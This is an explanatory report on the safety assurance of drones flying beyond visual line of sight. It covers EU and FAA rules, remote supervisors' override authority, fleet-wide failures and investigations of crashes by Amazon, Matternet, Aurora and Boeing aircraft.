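# Assurance of autonomous drones beyond visual line of sight: decision logs, override authority and escalation

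## What changes when a drone flies out of its operator's sight?

A drone flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) when no responsible person watches the aircraft directly. Companies fly this way to deliver parcels, inspect infrastructure and survey land, because a person on the ground can see a small aircraft only over a short distance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the EU's rulebook for drone operations, defines a flight within sight as one where the remote pilot keeps continuous, unaided visual contact and can steer the aircraft clear of other aircraft, people and obstacles. Any other flight is BVLOS. A live camera picture does not count as sight, because the contact must be unaided.

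Here, "operator" means the organisation that runs the flights, and "remote supervisor" means the person who watches one or more aircraft from the ground and can intervene. The legal term for this person is "remote pilot" or "flight coordinator".

When a drone flies out of its operator's sight, something other than a person watching it has to detect approaching aircraft and any drift off its route. Aviation rules were built around a pilot on board who had to see and avoid other aircraft, according to *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025) from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The American drone rules of 2016 kept that duty by requiring the remote pilot to keep the drone in view, and flights beyond sight have needed special permission since then. A general US rule for these flights went to the White House for review in July 2026, and the law gave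 the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

### One delivery, from launch to landing

Wing, a drone company owned by Alphabet, plans a delivery service in Houston, Texas. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026) describes a typical flight step by step. Each launch site, called a nest, is in a commercial car park, holds up to 24 aircraft and serves addresses within 6 miles (about 10 km). The lighter of the two main models weighs under 15 pounds (7 kg) with its package.

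The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing is the best guide to what the person in charge has on the screen, because it lists the information that the FAA expects a supervisor of many Wing aircraft to have. It is an imperfect guide because it requires human observers to scan the airspace around the drones, and it does not govern paid deliveries, since it forbids carrying other people's goods for pay beyond sight.

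Each Wing aircraft starts the day by hovering at about 6 feet for a minute to test its systems, and it gets no deliveries until it has completed the day's checks. When an order comes in, Wing's planning software picks an aircraft, draws a route to the address and back, and checks that route for conflicts with other flights. The drone receives the route before takeoff and then flies it. The software therefore makes many of the flight's decisions before the drone leaves the ground, including which schools to avoid at which hours.

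Where several companies fly, the check has to cover all their plans. Operators do this through unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM), a networked service they use to share flight plans, keep their drones apart and learn of aircraft that have left their plans. *FAA Grants Historic BVLOS Approval for Multiple Operators in DFW Area* (Magill, 2024) reported the FAA's first approval for more than one operator to fly beyond sight in the same airspace. The delivery companies Wing and Zipline were to share the airspace around Dallas, using UTM to keep their drones apart.

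Once it has a mission and clearance, the drone rises to 23 feet (7 m), hovers for 30 seconds to take on the package, and climbs to between 150 and 300 feet. From then on, the supervisor depends on the control link, the radio or network connection that carries commands to the aircraft and its status back. Under the waiver, the ground station must show the aircraft's altitude, position, direction, ground speed, distance, battery status, satellite navigation status and link strength in real time. It must also alert the supervisor to degraded performance, a lost link, an intrusion, or a breach of the geofence, a boundary stored in software.

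The drone cruises at a set speed of 59 mph (26 m/s), so an address at the edge of the nest's range is a little over six minutes away in still air. According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, onboard software checks the aircraft's health throughout the flight, while trained pilots make the safety decisions about local weather and air traffic.

Other aircraft are difficult to avoid because the pilot of a low-flying helicopter, for example, has usually not shared a flight plan with a drone traffic service. Detect-and-avoid systems take the place of the drone operator's eyes. A sensor or receiver picks up the other aircraft, software estimates whether the two paths will come too close, and the drone turns, descends or waits until the way is clear. How well this can work depends on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its position. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from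 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls aircraft that do so cooperative and those that don't non-cooperative. The usual broadcast is ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom* reports that Wing's drones use ADS-B to assess the airspace at the outset and then rely on detect-and-avoid in flight. An ADS-B receiver cannot detect an old light aircraft without a transmitter, and the FAA concedes that transmitters sometimes fall short of their specified performance. Detecting those aircraft requires other sensors, on the drone or on the ground.

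At the address, the drone descends vertically to 23 feet, hovers over the delivery point for about 30 seconds while it lowers the package on a line, and climbs away. Someone standing in the garden could see whether it was the right garden. The supervisor has a reported position, and the waiver's required displays do not include a camera picture. The drone then makes the same cruise in reverse and descends slowly onto an assigned pad.

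### When the flight leaves its plan

A contingency action is a planned response to trouble, which may be to hold position, return, land, or end the flight. The European Commission ties these responses to nested spaces. The flight geography is the airspace where the operator plans to fly. A contingency volume surrounds it, and contingency procedures apply there. A ground risk buffer surrounds both. The operator specifies this area to limit the danger to people below if the drone leaves the other two.

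If a gust pushes the delivery drone sideways out of its flight geography, the situation is abnormal but the operation is still in control, according to the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen's text of an older version of the European risk method. The drone can return home or land at a site the operator chose beforehand, or the pilot can take manual control. If those measures fail, the situation becomes an emergency, and the drone should land as soon as possible or a termination system should end the flight. A lost link needs its own rules because the supervisor can no longer choose any of these responses.

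The operating envelope is the full set of stated conditions and behaviour for which someone has argued that the flight is safe. It covers weather, speed, sensor health and software version as well as position. Wing's waiver, for example, allows flight at operational sites only with at least half a mile of visibility and clear of cloud. An exceedance is a recorded event in which the aircraft or its surroundings left the envelope. A height limit stays as the operator set it, but Wing updates its planning software every month, according to the FAA. Flights under June's version are evidence about July's only if somebody can show that the changes do not matter.

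The envelope is justified by a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe within those limits. The nearest equivalent in the EU regulation is the operational risk assessment in Article 11. The operator must describe the flights, propose safety objectives, identify the risks on the ground and in the air, list possible measures against them, and determine how robust those measures need to be. Robustness combines how much safety a measure adds with how well assured that gain is. An untested parachute would earn little credit, even if it would probably work.

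Two similar flights can need quite different safety arguments. The FAA (2025) described a delivery drone for Charlotte, North Carolina, that goes through the same general phases of flight as Wing's drones, at similar heights, but weighs about 92 pounds (42 kg) at takeoff. At the same speed, it has more than six times the kinetic energy of Wing's lighter model.

Article 11 also requires a level of safety equivalent to that of crewed aviation. The risk method published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2025) gives a figure of one mid-air collision per billion flight hours for airspace where a traffic control provider keeps aircraft apart. Twenty drones flying day and night would need about 5,700 years to log a billion hours. No operator can demonstrate such a rate by counting collisions over its flight hours, so the safety case has to rest largely on evidence about design,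 procedures and people, with the flight record used to check it.

### Automatic or autonomous

The Houston drone would probably not count as autonomous under EU law. Article 2(17) of the regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". However capable its software, a drone that plans its own route, avoids a helicopter and chooses its own landing spot is not in autonomous operation as long as a remote pilot can intervene. A simple drone that flies a fixed circuit with no receiver on board is in autonomous operation, because no pilot can reach it.

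Regulators have ruled out treating a drone as autonomous merely because its link has dropped, although a literal reading of the definition would do so. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on the same wording, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, treats an automatic return home after a lost link as a pre-programmed emergency procedure and therefore not as autonomous operation. Draft guidance in EASA's *UAS operations in the ‘open’ and ‘specific’ categories* likewise excluded from autonomous operation any phase in which the pilot loses the ability to intervene because of emergency procedures or a broken connection.

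EASA uses "autonomous" in another sense when it writes for the public. Its question-and-answer page *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?* describes an autonomous drone as one that flies safely without a pilot because artificial intelligence lets it cope with unforeseen emergencies. An automatic drone follows a route the operator set beforehand, and its pilot must take over when something happens that it was not programmed to handle. Because this distinction depends on the drone's competence, a very capable drone with a supervisor on the link is autonomous by the web page's definition but not under the regulation.

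The legal sense is easier to inspect, since one can check whether a working means of intervention exists. But the definition does not require that the supervisor be able to notice a problem, understand it and act in time, so a person may count as able to intervene while having no realistic chance of doing so.

Intervention takes several forms. An override is a command that replaces the current decision. It may come from a person or from another function, such as a safety monitor. A safety monitor is a simple, separately checked function that watches the main software and can block or replace its commands. A handoff transfers a decision, or control, from software to a person or back. Escalation passes an unresolved problem to the next level of authority, with a time limit and a default action in case nobody responds.

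### Twenty aircraft and one supervisor

In a hypothetical fleet, one remote supervisor oversees 20 delivery drones, each cruising at 20 m/s. The FAA waiver allows one pilot up to 100 aircraft, but only with observers on the ground and no paid cargo beyond sight. Compared with someone flying a single drone over a field, this supervisor works from reports instead of direct observation, has many aircraft to watch, and relies on software and services that can make many of them fail together.

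The move to reports is deliberate policy. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) calls for aviation to "move on from looking out of plexiglass windows" and for all aircraft to have electronic awareness of one another. Electronic reports reach much further than eyesight, but they depend on the aircraft. If a drone's satellite navigation is wrong by 50 metres, the drone flies 50 metres off its route while the map shows it on track, because both use the same faulty position. A person in the field would have seen the error. Reports also go out of date. At 20 m/s, a two-second-old position is 40 metres behind the aircraft. When the reports stop, the supervisor cannot tell from this alone whether the link has failed or the drone has crashed. There may also be no eyewitness, so investigators need logged decision events, each recording a choice with its inputs, alternatives, confidence,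 authority and result.

A supervisor watching twenty drones would have three seconds per minute for each if they divided their attention evenly. In practice, they look where alerts direct them, so the designer who sets the alert thresholds largely determines what they look at. If a drone is in trouble but triggers no alert, it looks the same to the supervisor as the nineteen healthy ones.

Shared failure is the least intuitive of the three changes. Suppose each aircraft has a one in a thousand chance of needing help in any given hour. If the causes are independent, such as a worn motor on one aircraft and a bird strike on another, two or more of the twenty aircraft will need help within the same hour about once in 5,300 hours. If the cause is common to the whole fleet, such as a bad software update, all twenty will need help together once in 1,000 hours. The reliability figure for a single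 aircraft is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it how often several aircraft will need help at once.

Drones in a fleet can share planning software, a control network, a traffic service, satellite navigation and a ground station. The FAA expects most BVLOS operations to rely on automated data services, some of which would supply avoidance instructions, and it says safe flight beyond sight depends on the quality of flight data. CSIS draws the wider conclusion that safety would come to depend on "a distributed system of software, networks, humans, and automated services" and no longer mainly on the individual aircraft. Wing's waiver requires that the failure of an individual system not interfere with any other drone. This is a sensible guard against a fault that spreads from one aircraft to others, but it doesn't address a bug that twenty drones already have because they run the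 same program. And if the control links all run over one mobile network, an outage would put twenty lost-link alerts on the screen within seconds, and the supervisor would have no way to send a command to any of the aircraft.

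## What have crashes of automated drones shown?

In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed within four minutes because of a software fault of a kind that can affect a whole fleet. Investigators' reports on this and other crashes trace events from sensor reading to impact, and some are detailed enough to show whether a person could have changed the outcome. Most of the American reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and determines their probable causes. In the clearest cases, the aircraft could still fly but came down because its software misidentified the aircraft's state and immediately acted on the error.

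### Two false landings

Software that lands an aircraft vertically has to detect the touchdown to stop the rotors. If it misses the touchdown, the rotors keep turning near people and property, and the aircraft can also fall if the software registers a touchdown while still in the air.

On 4 June 2019, Aurora Flight Sciences was testing a prototype passenger aircraft with eight lift motors at Manassas airport in Virginia. Nobody was on board. The pilot sat in a control station in an airport building, and an observer stood near the runway. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the crash, the flight controller switched to ground mode, which set the lift motors to idle, if it received either of two signals that the aircraft had landed. One came from squat switches, which close when the aircraft settles on the ground. The other was a spike in "jerk", the rate at which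 acceleration changes.

During the flight, the test engineers noticed brief gaps in the data and abnormal motor speeds. They decided to stop, and the pilot commanded an automatic landing. The aircraft had descended only slightly when the motors went to idle and it dropped onto the runway. The airframe had been vibrating at a resonant frequency, and the vibration had travelled through the structure into the flight controller. There it briefly exceeded the jerk threshold, which had been based on measurements of weaker vibrations, so the software registered a landing.

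The team had noticed trouble and sensibly commanded an automatic landing. But that was the manoeuvre in which the ground-sensing logic could idle the motors, so the command exposed the aircraft to the fault. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, which measures height by radio, but the ground-sensing logic did not use it in this test configuration. A rule against idling the motors above a few feet would probably have kept them running. Investigators could identify the cause because the aircraft had recorded both the accelerations and the change of mode.

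The Amazon drones crashed on 16 December 2024 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Both were MK30s, the six-propeller model that Amazon's Prime Air service uses for customer deliveries. The fullest account is a Bloomberg report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). One drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its pad to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m). According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, the drones shut down because faulty readings from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, led the software to register a landing.

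According to the same documents, a software update had made the lidar more likely to give false readings in rain. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update increased the sensor's sensitivity. Presumably a more sensitive lidar can pick up faint reflections from raindrops just below the aircraft and register them as the ground.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, an unofficial copy of the NTSB's record for one of the two drones, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. The finding does not mention rain, and there may not have been any. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, no rain fell in the area that day. The record lists the weather as good enough for flight by sight, but that doesn't rule out light rain,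 which can fall in good visibility. The role of the software update is therefore well supported, but the trigger is uncertain. If something other than rain caused the lidar's false readings, a ban on flying in rain would not have prevented the crashes.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, and its software accepted a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed, one person familiar with the design told Bloomberg. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people told Bloomberg that keeping them might have prevented the crashes. Under a two-of-three rule, a false lidar reading at 217 feet could not have stopped the motors by itself, because both switches would have been open.

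Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the drone now used several sensor inputs so that one incorrect lidar reading could not cause an accident. She declined to describe how this works.

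The anonymous sources' argument is plausible, although the NTSB's finding doesn't mention the switches. But the Aurora crash shows that switches alone aren't enough. Aurora's prototype had squat switches and still fell, because its software did not require them to agree with the jerk signal. The protection comes from requiring agreement between sensors that fail for different reasons, which Amazon could in principle do without switches.

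A free fall from 217 feet takes less than four seconds, so nobody could have saved either drone once its motors had stopped. There was a better chance to intervene in the four minutes between the crashes. If failures were independent and occurred once per thousand flight hours, the chance of the other drone failing within four minutes would be one in 15,000, so a supervisor could have suspected a common cause before anyone had read a log. It is less clear what the supervisor should have done about a drone already in the air, because a command to land might have set off the same shutdown.

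### Two estimates that disagreed over Zurich

In May 2019, the drone company Matternet was running a routine BVLOS service that carried blood samples across Zurich for Swiss Post. The remote supervisor, whom Matternet called a flight director, followed the drone's position over the mobile network and had four commands: land, hold, resume and return. Nobody could fly the drone by hand beyond visual line of sight.

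On 9 May a drone delivered samples to a university campus and set off empty for the hospital. About a minute later it stopped its own motors. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) recovered the memory card, and *Final Report No. 2390* reconstructs the flight from its data.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:37:35 | The drone takes off. |
| 10:38:22 | At 12.5 m/s, vibration begins to rise on all three motion sensors. |
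| 10:38:24 | Sensor 3 begins to deviate strongly from sensors 1 and 2. |
| 10:38:46 | Two estimates of the drone's motion differ by more than the limit. The software stops the motors and ejects the parachute. |
| 10:38:48 | The log records the impact. |

The drone had three motion sensors, but its software could compute only two estimates of position and attitude in parallel, and Matternet had based these on sensors 1 and 3. The STSB found this choice understandable, because sensor 2's readings had differed from those of the other two in test flights that January. On 9 May sensor 3's readings differed instead, so, as with Aurora's threshold, a setting that had suited earlier flights did not suit this one.

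Software can detect a disagreement between two estimates, but it cannot tell which is wrong without a third to compare them with. Newer versions of the flight software could compare three, and the maker of the flight controller had recommended the necessary setting a week before the crash. But it did so in an online forum, and its bulletin did not yet cover controllers bought as early as this one. The STSB said that a forum was the wrong place to publish a safety instruction.

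Unlike the false landings, this chain of events began with a real problem. The drone was pitching beyond its 20-degree limit, and vibration had already impaired its control. The STSB could not establish the source of the vibration, but thought a bird strike or earlier propeller damage more likely than a faulty sensor. It criticised the jump from a disagreement between two estimates to the most drastic response available.

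After the motors stopped, only the parachute could slow the drone's fall, but its cord ran over a sharp edge on the chassis and snapped. The drone fell from about 100 metres into a wood where a kindergarten group was playing. It landed roughly 50 metres from two teachers, who saw it come down but had heard no warning signal. The crash injured nobody. The STSB calculated that even with an intact parachute, the empty drone would have landed with about 118 joules of energy, above the 80 joules that many authorities use as the limit for fatal injury.

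A nearly identical Matternet drone had shut itself down in January 2019 after losing its satellite navigation signal. Its attitude was still stable, and the STSB concluded that a landing under power would have been possible in principle. The January case is better evidence than the May one that automatic termination can come too early, because the May drone may already have been beyond recovery. The STSB recommended that Matternet change the trigger conditions so that the drone would first try to end the flight in a controlled way.

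In May, 22 seconds passed between the first strong deviation and the shutdown, but the supervisor couldn't use that time because the vibration did not appear in the monitored data. The supervisor in the January case also had no chance to intervene.

Investigators could reconstruct the May failure partly because the drone logged sensor 2 even though its software was ignoring it. Without those readings, they would have had only two disagreeing sensors to go on, as the software did. They still could not match the sensor numbers in the log to the physical units, one of which lacked vibration damping. The height or one of the times is also probably wrong, because the log records the impact two seconds after the shutdown, while a free fall from 100 metres takes about four and a half seconds.

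Matternet then based the two estimates on sensors 1 and 2, which both have damping, and kept sensor 3 as a backup. This should make false disagreements rarer, although comparing two estimates still cannot show which is wrong. The company also removed the sharp edge, doubled the cord, fitted a louder siren and began using a tool to check every flight log for errors.

### Fallbacks that failed together

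Boeing's CV2, a prototype cargo aircraft with 12 motors and a maximum weight of 1,200 pounds (544 kg), crashed on 21 June 2019 even though it had correctly determined its own state. The aircraft flew pre-programmed routes. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the pilot could intervene only by sending it to a planned landing zone, ordering it to land immediately or cutting its power. The software could take the same three actions by itself.

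The software used all three responses that morning in Beeville, Texas. Soon after takeoff, a crosswind pushed the aircraft off course. The software detected the deviation and turned the aircraft towards the nearest landing zone, but it kept drifting. At an inner geofence, the software switched to an immediate landing. When the aircraft drifted as far as the outer geofence, the software cut power to every motor. The aircraft fell inside the test area, as Boeing had intended for such a case.

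The shutdown did protect anyone outside the test area. The two milder responses failed because the same wind that made them necessary caused strong vibration in the navigation system and left the aircraft too little space to turn. Boeing concluded that it had tested too little in high crosswinds, could not measure the wind well enough during flights and had placed the geofence too close to the landing zone. The pilot had no command that could have steered the aircraft back, and could only have chosen the same fallbacks sooner.

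Amazon found a different conflict between hazards when it tested the MK30's "Safe Contingent Land" function. If the drone meets an unexpected obstacle, bad weather or other traffic, it is supposed to switch to vertical flight, scan the ground and land in a clear spot, according to FLYING. On 21 February 2025, testers at Pendleton put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 hovering there. The MK30 detected the other drone and correctly descended, but it hit the cart on the way down.

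The drone came to rest beside the cart, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the test gives the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. It does not explain why the drone climbed again. The software may have treated the landed drone as still flying, or the collision may have damaged something. The report does not include the sensor data needed to tell which.

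The NTSB did not travel to the site and based its account on what Amazon reported. Its formal findings include "Aircraft control - Pilot", a category that fits poorly when software makes the decision. In the NTSB's own narrative, the drone detected the intruder and descended without any command from the pilot.

### A crane on the delivery route

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones making commercial deliveries hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a page on an independent site that republishes the NTSB's records, covers the drone that hit the crane first.

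Amazon's ground crews scanned the surroundings from rooftops in the morning and around midday. On the day of the crash, they scanned at about 6:58 and saw nothing in the way. A mobile crane had already arrived at a nearby building site, and workers raised it between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:47 a drone took off on a route about 200 feet above the ground. Its recorded track ends at 9:49:03, some 150 feet short of the crane, and at about that moment the crane driver felt an impact. The driver said the top of the crane was at about 197 feet.

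Another MK30 took off at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped. It also flew north and then east, according to the companion record, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). At 9:58 it descended from about 200 feet to 60 in four seconds, and contact with it ended about 160 feet beyond the crane. This fits a drone that was falling after it hit the boom, but FLYING considers it unclear whether the descent came before the impact.

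As far as the records show, both drones were in their planned positions at the planned height. The error was in the data about their surroundings, which was almost three hours old. A daily scan can detect a new building but can miss a crane, which can go up in half an hour.

Amazon finished its own review within a day or so. AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reported that the company was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" and promised to change its procedures to allow for moving obstacles. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Amazon stopped deliveries in Arizona on the Thursday after the collisions and planned to restart them on the Friday. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, disagreed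 with Amazon, telling the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem".

Amazon's statement could be true of the aircraft even if there was a systemic problem in the operation, which sent drones along a route that nobody had checked since early morning. It is also unclear why two MK30s hit a stationary crane in daylight, with ten miles of visibility, if the aircraft is supposed to land when it meets an unexpected obstacle. Their sensors may have missed a thin boom, or the landing function may not cover fast forward flight. The published records include tracks and heights but nothing about what the drones' cameras detected. The NTSB's files, as republished, are marked "factual report" and state no probable cause.

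People had more time to prevent a crash in this case than in any of the others. A rule that halted launches along a route where a drone had just disappeared would have kept the other drone on the ground, even if nobody knew about the crane. The records do not show what the supervisor saw during those seven minutes, or whether anyone considered a halt.

### Cables, a wall and the accidents of 2026

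On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed out of a customer's backyard after a delivery. The cable damaged its propellers, and the drone then made what Amazon called a "safe contingent landing". If this description is right, the function that had failed in the February test worked in service on a damaged aircraft. Amazon reported the event, and the FAA opened an investigation.

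A year later, on 20 November 2026, a similar accident had a worse result. An MK30 had just delivered shampoo in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, when it hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing and lost a propeller, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. It fell onto the neighbour's garage and got tangled in power lines. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026), an entry in a register of robot accidents based on press reports, records that the electricity company cut power to a nearby home so that someone could remove the drone. Amazon said the crash injured nobody.

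The customer, Jim Brennan, told a local television station that he had realised the drone was under a wire and would hit it as it rose. He had no way to command the drone. A remote supervisor can command it but may not be able to see the wire.

After the Zurich crash, the STSB recommended that Matternet add spare propulsion. It assumed that a motor lasts 1,600 hours on average and estimated one total failure per 400 flight hours with four motors and one per 85,333 hours with six. An MK30, which has six motors, still came down after losing a propeller in Michigan. The STSB also assumed that motors fail independently and that the rest of the aircraft stays intact, but a cable can break a propeller and pull the drone off balance at the same moment.

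In February 2026 an MK30 also struck an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports that a resident filmed it moving slowly towards the building before fragments fell. Amazon said that the drone was in vertical flight when it hit and that the company was investigating the cause, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026). A navigation error, a gust or a missed obstacle could each have looked like this on video, and only the drone's own data could distinguish them.

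Investigators have not yet published a cause for the Michigan crash either. The NTSB at first said only that it was gathering information, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) later reported that both the NTSB and the FAA were investigating.

### Test flights and selected cases

The false landings, the drift in Texas and the collision with the cart all happened during tests by Aurora, Boeing and Amazon. Test crashes are a poor guide to how often delivery drones fail, because engineers fly unfinished aircraft and, as Amazon says of its closed range, deliberately push them to their limits. Aurora had not connected its altimeter to the landing logic, and Boeing's aircraft had never flown for more than four minutes.

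Tests are a better guide to how drones fail, because the same logic can end up in service. Amazon was already delivering to customers with the MK30 when the two drones fell at Pendleton. It paused those deliveries in January 2025 and said the crashes were not the main reason. It cited a closely related problem, that dust around Phoenix could, in extremely rare cases, give the drones a wrong altitude. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing in March, and deliveries resumed in April. The safety case should establish how much new evidence such a change requires.

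The Zurich crash, the crane collisions, the cable strikes and the Richardson crash all happened in service, so they are more relevant to routine BVLOS flight. Only the Zurich crash has a published explanation of the full sequence from the sensors to the impact, and it appeared four years after the crash.

Investigators also choose which crashes to examine. The NTSB declined to investigate the Waco strike and called it a "non-action event", according to FLYING. The STSB opened its Zurich investigation because it saw "a significant potential for prevention" and because the crash had endangered people on the ground. Instructive or alarming crashes are therefore overrepresented in published reports. Nobody has published comparable counts of incidents and flights for Amazon, Wing and Zipline, so Amazon's presence in most of the recent cases here is not evidence that it is less safe than the other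 two.

Crash reports alone cannot show how often human intervention works, because a flight that a supervisor rescued would seldom produce an accident report. In almost all of these cases, the remote supervisor played no useful part. The reports also cannot give a failure rate, but even rare faults can matter when drones fly often. Amazon said in November 2026 that its drones flew nearly 6,000 times a day. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a million flights would appear about every five and a half months.

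## Whom do the rules hold responsible, and what records do they require?

Under Part 107, the American drone rules of 2016, each flight has one remote pilot in command, who holds an FAA certificate, is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. This suits a pilot who steers one drone by hand better than it suits a delivery fleet, where software makes most of the decisions and, as at Pendleton, can end a flight before anyone has time to react.

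The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes two new sets of rules, Part 108 for flight beyond visual line of sight and Part 146 for the companies that supply traffic data to drones. AirData, which sells flight-logging software, says the proposal moves accountability from the individual pilot to the organisation that runs the flights.

Part 108 was still a proposal on 3 December 2026. A June 2025 executive order called for a final rule within 240 days, according to the FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* for the proposal. That period ended on 1 February 2026. In late January, the FAA reopened the comment period to ask more about right of way and about devices that make aircraft electronically visible. The final rule was still under White House review. The legal deadline is 7 December, but the FAA may miss it. It missed its deadline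 for the proposal by more than ten months, according to AVweb. The final text may also differ from the proposal described here.

### A supervisor, a coordinator and no pilot's certificate

Under the proposal, operators with small fleets and lower-risk flights would need a permit, and those with larger, heavier or faster aircraft would need an operating certificate. Every applicant would have to name an operations supervisor.

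The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* makes the operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and security, for keeping flights within the rules and the aircraft's limits, and for staff training and knowledge. The operations supervisor need not watch any aircraft. The flight coordinator, who is the remote supervisor, directly oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary to keep conditions safe.

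The division of authority could matter in an emergency. AirData describes the operations supervisor as the final authority on the safe operation of all the operator's aircraft, while the coordinator handles individual flights. In Tolleson, somebody had about seven minutes to stop the launch of another drone towards the crane. The person at the screen was the most likely to notice that the first drone had vanished. If only a manager elsewhere could halt launches, that person would have spent part of the seven minutes finding the manager. An operator would have to specify who can halt launches in its own manual, which it must submit with its application.

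Neither person would need an FAA pilot's certificate, but both would need a security check, which may include fingerprints and a criminal records search. Pilot Institute, a training company, reports that a coordinator would need five supervised hours on the specific make and model, and another five every 12 months to stay current. A coordinator could easily complete five hours, roughly twenty Wing deliveries to the edge of a nest's range, without seeing a serious fault.

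Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, argues in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* that both roles should require an FAA certificate. Dispatchers exercise operational control over airline flights from the ground, and they must pass written and practical tests even though they never touch an aircraft's controls. The comparison is a good one because it shows that not handling the controls is no reason to exempt someone from an exam. But a general exam would teach a coordinator little about how one company's software behaves when a sensor fails. The operator's own training matters more for that, and the privacy assessment lists a training programme as a required submission only for applicants for the higher tier. A small delivery company operating under a permit could therefore have coordinators with neither an FAA certificate nor a training programme that the FAA had seen.

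The FAA calls the coordinator's controls "simplified user interaction". The coordinator gives high-level commands and the automation determines how to carry them out, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments. The aircraft must therefore be able to keep itself stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure, as Pilot Institute explains. Matternet's flight director in Zurich already worked in much this way, with four commands and no means of steering.

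The FAA would set no general limit on how many drones one coordinator may oversee. It would evaluate proposals to fly several at once case by case. It could then consider how much attention each type of aircraft needs, but the main safeguard against overloading a coordinator would be in individual approvals, which outsiders may find hard to compare across operators. Duquette similarly complains that the requirement for "adequate communications coverage" sets no numerical threshold, and suggests that the control link should be available more than 99% of the time. Even that would be fairly loose for a fleet. At exactly 99%, each of twenty drones would be out of contact for 36 seconds an hour, or 12 minutes an hour in total.

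### The manufacturer's share

Under Part 108, manufacturers would test their aircraft against standards agreed by industry and sign a declaration of compliance, instead of getting a traditional airworthiness certificate from the FAA. They would promise, among other things, to monitor the aircraft in service, correct safety problems by issuing bulletins, and give the FAA access to their data on request.

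The manufacturer would therefore have to correct a software fault like the one at Pendleton, and the coordinator on duty would have had no part in causing it. Responsibility for the Zurich crash is harder to assign. The maker of the flight controller had recommended a safer setting in an online forum, but it was only a supplier, and the declaration binds the manufacturer of the whole system, in that case Matternet. Part 108 would have required Matternet to warn its customers about a known fault, but it is less clear that the rule would have required the supplier to warn Matternet.

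Companies that provide automated data services, such as those that keep drones apart, would need their own FAA certificate and a separate authorisation for each service. An operator could also act as its own provider, so one company could build the drone, fly it and run the service that separates it from other traffic, as Wing and Amazon already do to varying degrees. This would make responsibility easier to trace, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice a mistake.

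### Where the drone flew, and why it acted

For each flight, operators would record the date, time and duration, the aircraft's registration, the purpose, the flight path with its altitudes, the landing locations and the names of the people assigned. They would also keep records of mechanical problems, maintenance and training.

With these records, an investigator could establish where a drone flew but usually not why it acted as it did. For the first Pendleton crash, they would have shown a flight path that ended in a fall from 217 feet, but not the false lidar reading or the moment when the software registered a landing. In Zurich, the explanation came from the readings of three motion sensors, one of which the software was ignoring, and the FAA's list would not have required Matternet to save those readings. The records required for the Tolleson flights would have been much like the tracks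 that the NTSB has already released, which don't show whether the drones ever detected the crane.

Manufacturers would also have to keep records of each aircraft's configuration, and data service providers would have to record their software revisions. By matching these records to flight dates, an investigator could find that a run of crashes began just after an update. This would suggest that the update was responsible, but would not show how the fault worked.

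The omission of the coordinator's actions is more troubling. The flight record would include the coordinator's name, but the FAA's list does not include the alerts the coordinator saw or the commands they gave. After a crash, the FAA would know whom to question but might have no evidence to check the answers against, and a coordinator who acted correctly might be unable to prove it.

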